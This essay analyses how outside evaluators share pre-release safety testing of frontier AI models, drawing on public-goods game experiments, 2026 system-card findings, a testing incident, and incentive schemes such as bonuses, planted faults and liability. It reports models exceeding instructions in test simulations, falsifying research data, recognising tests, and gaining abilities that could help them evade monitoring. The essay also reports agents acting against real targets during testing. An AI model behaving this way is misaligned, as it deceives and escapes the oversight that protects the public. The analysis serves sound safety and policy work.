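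The ten-player groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, at the same university, did much worse under uncertainty. One likely reason is that they made a single decision, while the six-player groups had ten rounds. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they believe enough others will. Over ten rounds, they can give €2, see whether the others do the same, and then decide whether to continue.

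When the threshold was uncertain, groups that gave more in the first round also tended to give more later. The correlation was 0.72 when the odds were known and 0.78 when they weren't. Proposals predicted later contributions less well, and when the odds were unknown, the correlation was not statistically significant. The group with the lowest total gave €6 in the first round and €26 overall, while the most generous group with unknown odds gave €14 in the first round and €118 overall. When the threshold was known, groups that started slowly caught up.

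Disappointment seems to explain some of the difference. Only 3% of players with a known threshold said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 25% with known odds and 40% with unknown odds. Still, the correlations don't prove that a good start causes later generosity, because a group of generous people would give more in every round. The consistency of individual players at Nottingham makes this explanation a serious possibility.

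An early working paper by Dannenberg and colleagues includes two more treatments and 50 groups in all. In 31 of these, the group gave at least €12 in total in the first round, enough to put it on course for €120. Eleven of the 31 had one member who gave nothing, which the others made up for, but none had two such members. In one treatment, players had a better idea of the threshold because values near €120 were the most likely, and there first-round contributions didn't reliably predict later ones.

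Evaluators who don't know how much testing is enough may therefore do better to start testing where the others can see it than to announce an ambitious target, because testing costs money and is therefore harder to fake than a proposal.

### When one low contribution is enough to fail

In all these games, players could make up for others who gave too little. A later experiment in Vienna compared this arrangement with a weakest-link game. Its 580 students played in groups of ten, under rules close to those of Barrett and Dannenberg, with a loss of €15 for missing the threshold. Some groups had to give at least 150 tokens in total, while in others every player had to give at least 15. Each student played twice with different partners, first without messages and then with proposals and pledges.

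| Average chance of reaching the threshold | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Group total must reach 150 | 30% | 60% |
| Group total must reach an unknown number from 100 to 200 | 37% | 50% |
| Every player must reach 15 | 30% | 90% |
| Every player must reach an unknown number from 10 to 20 | 2% | 15% |

Messages helped most in the weakest-link game with a known threshold. With messages, 99 of the 100 players in this version gave at least 15 tokens. The other player gave ten, and only that player's group failed. Practice may have contributed, since the round with messages always came second, but the students learned nothing about the first round's results before playing the second.

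Uncertainty made such failures common. When the individual threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 20, players gave about as much on average as when they knew it was 15, but 5% gave nothing. At that rate, a group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one person who gives nothing. In the experiment, 40% of the groups were certain to fail because somebody gave fewer than ten tokens, the lowest possible threshold. At the same 5% rate, a group of three specialist evaluators would fail 14% of the time and a group of five would fail 23% of the time. Average effort is therefore a poor measure of safety when each evaluator covers a domain that nobody else can test.

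When contributions were added together, the Vienna results appear to contradict those from Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment in Magdeburg. Uncertainty barely reduced the chance of success in Vienna, and 74% of groups succeeded with a threshold between 140 and 160, compared with none in Magdeburg. Lower prices explain part of the difference. The expensive tokens cost €0.50 in Vienna, or €0.45 after the side benefit, instead of €1. This raises the dividing line for the width of the threshold range from 15.8 tokens to 33. A range of 20 was therefore too wide in Magdeburg but narrow enough in Vienna, so the condition correctly predicts that only the Vienna groups would do well.

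Prices can't explain the results for the range from 100 to 200, which was too wide in both experiments. A quarter of the Vienna players gave all 20 of their tokens, although each expensive token cost them three times what it was worth to them. They also kept their pledges much more often than the Magdeburg students did. The Magdeburg students, unlike those in Vienna, had played five practice rounds and may have learned that people break their pledges. Being generous also cost less in Vienna, and neither experiment separates the two explanations.

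Evaluators who test one model after another will learn how reliable their colleagues are, as the Magdeburg students could. But those students changed partners after every practice round, so breaking a pledge didn't affect how their next partners treated them. An evaluator that broke a pledge would probably work with the same colleagues again on the next model, so it has a reason to keep its word, one that neither group of students had.

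### From students to evaluators

The experiments are most relevant to evaluators whose private losses are well above their costs. With a known threshold, the ratio of the loss to the saving from giving nothing was 1.8 in the six-player games and 2.9 in Barrett and Dannenberg's. For the five evaluators who each do $200,000 of work to avoid a $500,000 loss, the ratio is 2.5. When poor access raises the cost to $400,000 and the loss falls to $250,000, it is 0.6. None of these experiments tested a known threshold with a ratio below 1. The closest evidence comes from the games with uncertain thresholds, where some groups gave much more than others but none could be sure of success.

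Evaluators have some advantages over the students. They are fewer than the players in the ten-player games, and they can do more than exchange numbers on a screen. Barrett and Dannenberg's review of earlier research found that communication generally works best face to face in small groups, where people can discuss the problem and make promises they feel bound to keep. Confidentiality agreements with developers may take away some of this advantage if evaluators can't tell each other what they have agreed to test.

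The students had identical budgets, costs and losses, so a fair share was easy to identify. When the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was known, 56% of players bought exactly 15. Five evaluators that differ in staff, access and fear of blame have no such obvious fair share, and each may favour the division that gives it the least work.

Everyone could also count the chips, whereas people can tell little about an evaluator's coverage from its hours. This weakens the case for early work as a signal. To be confident that the work was real, colleagues would need to see some results, such as a new test they could run themselves.

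The laboratory losses differed from the evaluator's in kind as well as size. In the laboratory, failure cost every player money almost at once, and nobody had to trace the blame. The evaluator's private loss of $250,000 is an expected loss, based on a 2.5% chance of losing $10 million, perhaps years later. People may dismiss such a small chance or exaggerate it, and these experiments can't show which. Barrett and Dannenberg found that cautious players, who would rather give up €20 than face an even chance of losing €40, contributed no more than anyone else, but their players faced a loss of €20 at most.

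Each student decided alone, whereas an evaluator is an organisation with managers and contracts. A contract may make deliberate desertion rarer than it was among the students. But illness, staff shortages and delayed access, which the students did not face, could still make missing work more common.

Finally, failure in all these games hurt only the players, so the results can't show how much difference an evaluator's conscience would make when the public is at risk. The Nottingham experiment gives a small hint, because the organisers promised to spend all contributions on planting trees, and more than a third of the players still gave less than their share.

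## How outside testing of frontier models was shared in 2025 and 2026

The students in these experiments knew the size of their group and could see at the end what everyone had given. AI evaluators have no such record. The closest thing is the system card, in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and testing, including some of the outside testers' work. System cards, evaluators' own reports and news coverage suggest two large differences from the five-evaluator game: most outside testers work alone on one kind of risk, and the developer largely controls how much time they get.

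### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical", the higher of its two danger levels for cyberattacks. The table sorts the outside testing reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) by risk. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that somebody plants in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page.

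| Risk | Outside testers | Number | Access or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | SecureBio | One | Pre-release version and a version that doesn't refuse |
| Help with chemical weapons | – | None | – |
| Cyberattacks | Irregular | One | Isolated systems without public internet |
| AI research that improves AI | – | None | – |
| Deception, sabotage and ignoring limits | AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Two | Three days for Apollo |
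| Ability to evade monitoring | AI Security Institute | One | "Limited" time |
| Jailbreaks | Four private firms, plus SecureBio for biology | Five | The four firms could see how safeguards at each stage responded |
| Prompt injection | Gray Swan | One | Version with safeguards on |

Two of the eight risks had no outside tester, four had one and two had several. OpenAI gave no dates for these tests and stated the length of only one, Apollo's.

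SecureBio's work covers chemistry indirectly, because OpenAI tests mainly for biological dangers, which it considers potentially more severe, and treats the results as a guide to chemical ones. For AI research, OpenAI relied on five tests of its own to conclude that Astra was below its "High" level, and the card includes no outside result that supports or contradicts this conclusion. METR's work on Mythos 5, which used long software tasks, shows that outsiders can at least test related skills.

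The card's sections on biology, cyberattacks and AI research also contain no results from the American government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre has an agreement with OpenAI, so it may have tested Astra without OpenAI mentioning it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the centre had added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, OpenAI and Anthropic.

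Because so many areas had only one outside tester, the arrangement looks more like the game of specialists than the game with a shared total. If SecureBio had withdrawn, extra weeks of testing by Irregular would not have replaced any of the biology testing.

Where several testers overlapped, they found different things. OpenAI had checked whether Astra would attack a decoy outside its assigned target when the assigned task was too hard, and saw no attempts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a different simulation, in which the agent faced a difficult cyber exercise and seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra took actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Because this was a simulation, and Astra often considered that it might be, AISI couldn't tell how far the behaviour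 would carry over to real systems. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task.

A second run of OpenAI's decoy test would probably have found nothing new. AISI's test contributed more because it used a different method, as Littlewood and colleagues' work on software faults would predict.

OpenAI's own cyberattack test produced a more worrying result than Irregular's. In Irregular's test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts let Astra work with up to 64 subordinate agents, and after 41 hours in total it had a working attack on the official release of a widely used browser. The two teams may define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI didn't report how long Irregular let its attempts run. But with only Irregular's results,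 the case for the Critical rating would have been weaker.

The difference also suggests that tester-weeks are an incomplete measure of coverage. AISI has found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changes how capable it appears. Two evaluators with the same staff and number of days could therefore do very different amounts of useful testing if only one could afford long runs.

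### How long testers get

Charnock and colleagues surveyed current practice and found that the time outside evaluators had to test a model before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days, and was sometimes less than a week. Longer periods let evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and repeat them, but also take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

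If an evaluator has to wait until release, safeguards on the public version can hide what the model is able to do, and usage limits can prevent enough trials for a reliable result. The findings also come too late to affect the decision to release.

The developer's timetable affects the general test for full coverage because it limits k_i, the most tester-weeks that evaluator i can supply. Suppose five evaluators each put six people on a model. In three working days, each can supply 3.6 tester-weeks, for a total of 18. In 20 working days, each can supply 24, for a total of 120. If the threshold is 100, the evaluators can't reach it in three days, and increasing their private losses, such as blame, wouldn't change that. The team sizes are invented, since OpenAI didn't say how many people Apollo used, but a shorter window reduces the testing that a team of any size can supply.

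A larger team could make up some of the lost time, but it couldn't easily speed up work that has to happen in sequence, such as reading the first results before designing a better test.

Testing also depends on how much information evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues suggest the most limited access for a minor update and the fullest for a model that represents a step change. Astra seems to belong in the second group. OpenAI described the four jailbreak firms' access as "grey-box", meaning that they could see how different safeguards responded. Charnock and colleagues use the term differently, for a limited view of the model's internals, so anyone comparing two evaluators' access would need to know which meaning applied.

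Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, on two of the three days of testing. It hadn't had that access for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some of Astra's results with those of the older GPT-5.5. About half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning-effort setting included a statement that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model either way.

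AISI also disclosed the limits of its work on monitoring. It found that Astra could do much harder mathematics than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and had more control over what its written reasoning contained. Both abilities could help a model avoid detection. But AISI didn't test directly whether Astra would evade a monitor, and it couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

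In both cases, an evaluator did the work it had time for and warned readers not to infer much from it. Counting contributors would give two shares of testing, but coverage, as the threshold game defines it, may have been close to zero for some of the dangers.

### Nine weeks without the riskiest cyber tests

On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that some of the AI agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Its *Incident Report* (2026) found such actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, which it described as common practice in such tests. It contained the activity within about an hour and found no evidence that it caused harm.

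AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity, after an interruption of about nine weeks.

Other cyber testing stopped around the same time. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that Irregular had paused some evaluations after a configuration mistake let OpenAI's models reach the public internet. Anthropic found problems of its own and, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*, "paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models".

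These interruptions all happened because models had become more capable than the test systems' designers had allowed for. A shared cause like this weakens the protection that a second evaluator provides. Suppose two cyber testers could stand in for each other, and each is out of action 10% of the time. Both are out 1% of the time if their interruptions are independent, but a little over 5% of the time if half of each tester's interruptions come from events that stop everybody. An evaluator that uses different systems and methods is therefore a better backup than an equally skilled one that works in the same way.

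OpenAI released Astra in the sixth week after AISI's discovery, while the highest-risk tests were still on hold. Irregular and OpenAI's own experts supplied the cyber results in the system card. AISI continued with tests that didn't need a real network, including its simulation of agents going beyond their instructions. The card describes how AISI "intends" to monitor the model during cyber evaluations, which suggests that at least some of those evaluations were still to come.

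AISI published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release. It had tested the models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. This was AISI's hardest such exercise so far, and both versions of Astra solved it. The published summary doesn't give the test dates.

So another evaluator covered part of the gap, and there is no sign that OpenAI delayed Astra to wait for AISI's cyber work. It is unclear whether AISI would have tested Astra's cyber abilities before release without the incident, and what it might have found. It is also unclear which of Anthropic's models went without outside cyber tests, or whether Anthropic delayed any of them.

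The incident shows that testing can itself cause harm, which the threshold game leaves out. In the running example, a share of testing costs an evaluator $200,000, and a shortfall would cost it $500,000. Suppose the work also carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the evaluator $5 million. The expected cost of testing then rises by $100,000, to $300,000. The evaluator still has reason to test, but one that would lose only $250,000 from a shortfall no longer does. Better containment would make an accident less likely, but it would also raise the cost of each week of testing.

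It was a good sign that AISI published a detailed account of its own mistakes within weeks and planned to have METR review the incident independently. An evaluator that expects to lose its access or funding after such an admission would have less reason to make one.

### A request from the White House

On 25 September, while AISI was preparing to resume, several news sites reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The original report appears to be Politico's, since INFOX.ru's *США попросили OpenAI и Anthropic отложить доступ Британии к новым моделям ИИ* (2026) credits Politico in its headline.

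*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

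The administration reversed its request soon afterwards. On 11 October, sixteen days after the first reports of the request, the Telegraph was the first to report that developers could again give AISI early access without running afoul of the administration. The Straits Times relayed the news the next day in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The request may not explain everything AISI missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Anthropic's own pause on outside cyber tests might explain the earlier refusal, but this is a guess.

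The American centre was the obvious body to cover the gap, and the request may have given it more time with the models. None of these reports shows which models the centre tested during those 16 days, what it found, or whether any company postponed a release so that AISI could catch up.

OpenAI had released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, just before the news broke. Its accounts of how aligned the models are and how easily people can monitor them contain only its own results. The company may have thought that cheaper models related to Astra needed less outside scrutiny.

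Testing in sequence needn't reduce the total amount of testing. If the American centre shared its results promptly, AISI could avoid repeating its tests and concentrate on what was missing. The two governments have cooperated on testing before. They agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and later that year they published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, AISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber abilities, done jointly with the American centre.

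With a fixed release date, however, the second tester gets only the time that remains. If a developer allows ten working days and the first agency takes seven, the second has three. AISI's share of the testing would then shrink even if it was willing to test more, as Apollo's did under a three-day limit.

The pivotal-shortfall condition barely applies to a case like this. It concerns whether an evaluator would choose to withhold its share, but here a government asked the developers to withhold the model, so a bigger private loss for AISI would have made no difference.

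### Staying on good terms with developers

AISI can't compel any company to provide a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release, but notes that it depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow louder. If access depends on goodwill, an institute might lose it by embarrassing a developer or campaigning for strict laws.

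AISI has a more optimistic explanation of why companies cooperate. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and it attributed developers' continued interest to work that was rigorous, reproducible and relevant to real risks. This is probably partly right, because a developer that wants to avoid a disaster benefits when a tester finds problems, especially if the developer learns about them privately and has time to fix them.

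Both accounts can be true, and they pull the evaluator's incentives in different directions. Let a_i be the expected cost of an accident during testing, and let r_i be what evaluator i expects to lose by annoying the developer. The condition for doing a full share becomes

c·x_i + a_i + r_i ≤ ℓ_i

Suppose thorough work has a 20% chance of producing a finding that the developer dislikes, and such a finding gives the evaluator a 50% chance of losing future work worth $2.5 million. Then r_i is $250,000. Adding $200,000 for the work and $100,000 for possible accidents brings the cost of a full share to $550,000, which is more than the $500,000 private loss. The evaluator would do better to hold back, even though the work itself costs no more than before. If developers reward testers who find problems, r_i is negative and the incentive to test becomes stronger.

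These figures are invented, and r_i would be hard to estimate for a real evaluator. An evaluator is also unlikely to refuse to test. If it worries about its access, it could still spend the agreed number of days testing but choose less awkward questions and write a gentler report, and to outsiders it would appear to have done its share.

Private firms have the most obvious reason to please developers, because developers are their customers. Government bodies get their money elsewhere, but their funders can also put pressure on them. In November 2026, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that officials at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, and the request raised concerns about that independence.

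How much a public institute weighs harm to citizens depends partly on the people it answers to, and their priorities can change quickly. Axios described the American government's new interest in testing in May as a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first to beat China. Closer ties to the White House could bring more money and attention for testing at some times and pressure to approve American models at others. The Associated Press report doesn't establish that anyone has altered a test result.

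### Whether a finding changes the release

A missing share matters only if the developer would have acted on the evaluator's warning.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that outside red teams had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI couldn't properly test whether the final configuration worked. Transformer argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that it did. That seems slightly too harsh, given the outside red teams, but OpenAI had hired them and reported their results itself.

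It is harder to tell what the outside work changed for Astra. Irregular's results supported the Critical rating, which led to stronger safeguards. But OpenAI's own experts had found more serious abilities, and the company had suspected well before launch that the model might reach that level. OpenAI would very likely have reached the same conclusion without Irregular, so in the game's terms Irregular's share wasn't pivotal for the rating.

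AISI's simulation was more plausibly pivotal for what people know about Astra, since OpenAI's decoy test had found no attacks. OpenAI published AISI's finding and released the model. It also extended a monitoring system that looks for agents exceeding their instructions to cover customers' use of Astra. OpenAI linked that decision to its experience of using the model internally, and the system card doesn't make clear whether AISI's result also influenced it.

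OpenAI's leadership had the final say, on the advice of an internal safety group, and no outside tester had a veto. The strongest outside influence on a release that year may have come from the American government, acting on security grounds. In June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch.

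Outside tests can also come too late, because some dangers arise before release. The actions AISI detected in July took place during testing, in settings the public never had access to. AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. OpenAI seems to agree. It tightened its controls on training and testing after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI staff could use the model widely.

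That evaluation was internal. Apollo had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra. If a model could do damage inside the company several months before release, 100 tester-weeks just before release would not reduce that risk, however fairly the evaluators divided them.

So outside testers can miss dangers because they may start after the company's first risky internal uses of a model, and they may finish before the developer settles on the version to release publicly. A sensible coverage target would have to specify when testing happens as well as how much is done.

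### No total and no shares

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players proposed a total before they pledged, and those who knew the threshold mostly settled on it. Evaluators don't appear to have a similar way to agree on a total. No public body seems to set a total amount of outside testing for a new model or divide it among evaluators.

Most of the agreements are between one testing body and one developer. AISI, for example, has separate agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the American centre has its own set. Each agreement can give a tester useful work even if nobody checks whether the agreements together leave a gap.

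Governments coordinate on methods through an international network of public institutes, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes members comparing tools and discussing the problems of testing agents. This coordination could make it easier for institutes to use each other's work, which they would need to do under any division of labour.

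AISI also hopes to develop best practice with industry that could later inform formal standards, but it has said it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. The American government finalised a voluntary testing framework in August. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check whether it set an amount of testing or assigned anyone a share of it.

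AISI has released a tool that helps decide when a single test has run for long enough. It continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise, which can free evaluators to work on other things. The tool can't identify a dangerous ability that nobody has written a test for.

At present, the developer comes closest to acting as coordinator. It chooses many of the outside testers, decides what they can see and knows what its own staff have already covered. In some areas, it also does far more testing than they do. OpenAI estimated that just one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 hours of computing, or about 23 years on a single standard AI chip. For many dangerous abilities, OpenAI published the score at which it would start to worry, but not how much testing, or by whom, would be enough to trust a score below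 that level.

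## Payments, penalties and legal duties that change the condition

Poor access doubled the cost of testing, so the five evaluators no longer had a reason to do it. Each would spend $400,000 on its 20 weeks of testing to avoid an expected loss of $250,000, so its private loss is $150,000 too small to justify the cost. Outsiders can close this gap by paying evaluators, penalising them or making the developer wait for them. The figures used to test these remedies are invented, like those in the original example.

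### A bonus for the whole group

Suppose a foundation promises each evaluator $150,000 only if verified coverage reaches 100 weeks. An evaluator that holds back still saves $400,000, but it now loses the bonus as well as the $250,000. The condition just holds, and a slightly larger bonus would make working better for each evaluator than holding back. The five bonuses cover $750,000 of the $2 million cost of testing, and the evaluators bear the other $1.25 million because they fear blame.

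"Nobody tests" is still an equilibrium, since a lone evaluator would have to spend $2 million to gain $400,000. The bonus also works only if evaluators trust each other. If π is the chance that the other four all finish and B is the bonus, an evaluator has reason to do its share only if

c·x_i ≤ π × (ℓ_i + B)

A bonus of $150,000 is enough only if π is 100%. If each of the other four has a 95% chance of finishing, π is 81% and the bonus has to be about $241,000. If each has a 90% chance, the bonus has to be about $360,000.

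Refunds like those in Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight game can address this fear. If the group falls short, the foundation can repay the testing costs of every evaluator that did its share. The table shows one evaluator's result, in thousands of dollars, when the bonus is $160,000.

| | The other four finish | Somebody else falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Does its share, no refund | −240 | −650 |
| Does its share, full refund | −240 | −250 |
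| Does nothing | −250 | −250 |

With a full refund, an evaluator never does worse by working. But it also does no better if another evaluator falls short, so "nobody tests" remains an equilibrium. Refunding $410,000 instead of $400,000 removes that equilibrium, because working is then $10,000 better whatever the others do.

The refund needn't cost the foundation more. If every evaluator has a 95% chance of finishing, the $241,000 bonus and a $150,000 bonus with $400,000 refunds each cost about $933,000 on average. The refund's advantage is that it still works if the evaluators are too pessimistic about each other.

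The refund has two drawbacks. Because it is larger than the bonus, an evaluator that fears blame less than the foundation assumed may be better off if another evaluator fails, and so has little reason to help one that is struggling. The foundation also has to know which evaluators did their share, whereas with the bonus alone it needs to know only the total.

### Paying for a safety margin

A margin above the threshold normally weakens the incentive to test, because no single share is then needed. A contract can restore the incentive by setting its own target. If the target is 110 weeks and the group supplies 109, nobody gets a bonus, so every share is needed for the group to be paid.

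But the bonus has to be larger. With a target of 110, each evaluator owes 22 weeks. An evaluator that cut 10 weeks would leave the total at 100, which is still enough to catch the capability. It would save $200,000 and lose only its bonus, so the bonus has to be at least $200,000. The next table shows the same calculation for other targets, along with a check that no evaluator would gain by doing nothing.

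| Contract target (weeks) | Share of each evaluator (weeks) | Bonus needed for each | Total bonuses | Total cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | $150,000 | $750,000 | $2.0 million |
| 105 | 21 | $170,000 | $850,000 | $2.1 million |
| 110 | 22 | $200,000 | $1.0 million | $2.2 million |
| 120 | 24 | $400,000 | $2.0 million | $2.4 million |
| 125 | 25 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

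The first five weeks of margin add $100,000 to the bonuses, exactly what those weeks cost. After that, the bonuses rise faster than the cost of testing, because an evaluator can cut more and more of its work without risking blame. At 125 weeks, any four evaluators are enough to reach the threshold, so fear of blame gives no evaluator a reason to test and the bonuses have to cover the full cost of testing.

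All-or-nothing payment may also be hard to enforce. If the group reaches 109 weeks, the foundation gets more than enough testing for free, while four evaluators that kept their word get nothing. The foundation would probably face pressure to pay anyway, and evaluators that expected it to give in would have less reason to finish. The foundation could make its threat to withhold payment more credible by depositing the money with a third party that must give it to another cause if the group misses the target.

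### Why not simply buy the testing?

An obvious objection is that all this is unnecessary, because the foundation could pay each evaluator $400,000 for 20 weeks of verified work. It would spend $2 million to prevent $50 million of expected harm, and no evaluator would need to worry about what the others were doing.

This objection is right if the foundation can verify coverage. Testing is then an ordinary purchase, and the threshold game matters only for someone who can't afford the full price. But outsiders can usually verify hours and reports much more easily than quality. An evaluator that filled its 20 weeks with old automated tests for $120,000 would save $280,000 and still collect its $400,000 fee. That saving exceeds even its full private loss of $250,000, so although direct payment gets the evaluator to take part, it still has reason to do the work badly.

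In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) considered groups that produce something together when nobody can see how hard each member works. He showed that if the members divide everything they produce among themselves, no division gives all of them reason to make the best effort for the group. Suppose an extra week of work by any of five partners would cost that partner $20,000 and add $30,000 to their joint income. With equal shares, the partner who did the work would receive only $6,000 of the added income. Each partner would need a two-thirds share to cover the $20,000, which is impossible for all five at once.

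Holmström's solution was to let some of the money leave the group. An outsider pays everyone if the joint result reaches a target and keeps the money if it doesn't, without having to watch anyone work. The joint bonus works this way. Holmström's negative result is about output that rises smoothly with effort. It applies less well to testing with a sharp threshold, where each member can already be pivotal.

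The scheme requires the outsider to see the joint result, but the foundation can't see total coverage. It could instead wait and pay a bonus only if no disaster happens. Because a shortfall makes a disaster only 5 percentage points more likely, closing a gap of $150,000 would take a bonus of $3 million per evaluator. The foundation would nearly always have to pay all five evaluators, at a total cost of $15 million, more than seven times the cost of the testing.

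### Planted faults

A foundation that wants a quicker measure of quality can plant some faults itself, as the researchers did in the railway experiment. It would have dangerous behaviours hidden in the model and make part of each evaluator's fee depend on finding them.

Suppose careful testing has a 90% chance of finding a planted fault and the old automated tests have a 20% chance. If there is one planted fault, working carefully raises an evaluator's chance of payment by 70 percentage points. Leaving fear of blame aside, the payment has to be at least $400,000 to offset the $280,000 the evaluator could save by working badly.

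Planting several faults makes a better test. If the foundation plants five and pays for finding at least three, a careful evaluator succeeds 99% of the time and a careless one 6% of the time, assuming that each fault is found or missed independently. A payment of $300,000 is then enough. The foundation doesn't have to add this to the fee. It can pay $100,000 of the fee for the hours and hold back the other $300,000 until it has scored the results. A careful evaluator would then fall about $3,000 short of covering its costs on average.

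The planted faults should be hard enough that careless evaluators miss them, but not so hard that careful ones do too. A developer might choose easy faults to make its outside testing look thorough, so someone else should choose them. Evaluators should also report everything they find before learning which faults were planted. Otherwise, an evaluator might stop looking after finding three.

### When the developer pays

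So far, the payer has been a foundation that wants good testing. Commercial evaluators usually get their money from developers, who may want favorable results. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which an evaluator depends on fees from the companies it evaluates. They had in mind the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, earned fees from the issuers whose debt they rated.

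Their simulated market has six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 monthly rounds, the evaluator publishes scores on up to 13 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In one version, fixed rules determine what everyone does. In the other, AI language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator.

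To represent capture, Dave and colleagues let developers pay to submit several versions of a model each month, with only the best score counting. Paying developers also got early information about how new benchmarks would be scored. Even if a developer's versions are all equally good, the best of ten scores will be higher than average by luck. Meta did something similar when it privately tested 27 versions on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

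The researchers compared this market with one that had no such fees. In 30 runs with fixed rules, fees made the market more concentrated in a few companies, but the difference could easily have been chance. In two runs with language models, the market became less concentrated. In both runs, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened slightly, and developers put a slightly smaller share of their budgets into safety.

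Dave and colleagues acknowledge that two runs can't establish much. The wider gap is also roughly what they should have expected, because they gave developers a way to raise their scores without improving their models. They removed the usual delay in reporting scores too, to show the mechanism at its most extreme.

Unlike the five-evaluator game, the simulation concerns public leaderboards, not tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and it has only one evaluator. That evaluator's reputation can't suffer, so the simulation can't show whether a paid evaluator would do less work or fear blame less. Its most useful lesson is probably that contracts should prevent a developer that pays for testing from also buying an early look at the tests or choosing which of several results to publish.

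### Liability and its limits

Instead of adding a bonus, a government could make failure more expensive. A shortfall makes harm 5 percentage points more likely, so the chance of tracing the failure multiplied by the loss from blame has to reach $8 million. Raising either the chance of tracing from 50% to 80% or the loss from $10 million to $16 million is just enough.

A public register of who had agreed to test what would probably raise the chance of tracing. Courts could raise the loss by awarding damages, but an organisation can't lose more than it has. If everything an evaluator owns, including the value of its future work, is worth $6 million, its private loss can't exceed $300,000 even if blame is certain. No fine or lawsuit could then make it worth spending $400,000.

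A government could require evaluators to carry insurance to ensure that victims are compensated. But an insured evaluator has less to lose from poor work unless its insurer checks the work or charges careless evaluators more. The insurer would then face the same problem of judging quality.

Liability also gives evaluators a reason to stay out, because an evaluator that never agrees to test has no share of the testing to miss. If staying out lets it escape blame, signing up costs it $400,000, whether it does the work or accepts the expected penalty, while staying out costs nothing. Somebody would have to pay it at least $400,000 to take part. The joint bonus has the same problem because most of its incentive comes from blame.

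The necessary fee depends on how courts assign blame. Suppose there is a 2% chance of disaster even with full coverage, and courts hold evaluators liable for any disaster they failed to prevent. Holding back still adds 5 percentage points to the risk, so the incentive to work is the same. But with an 80% chance of tracing and a $10 million loss, a careful evaluator now expects to lose $160,000 through bad luck, and will want a fee of at least $560,000. If courts penalise only evaluators that did less than they promised, the fee doesn't have to cover the extra $160,000, but the courts have to decide whether the work was good enough, perhaps years later.

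A penalty meant to strengthen testing could end testing for biological weapons if it drives away the only evaluator able to do that work.

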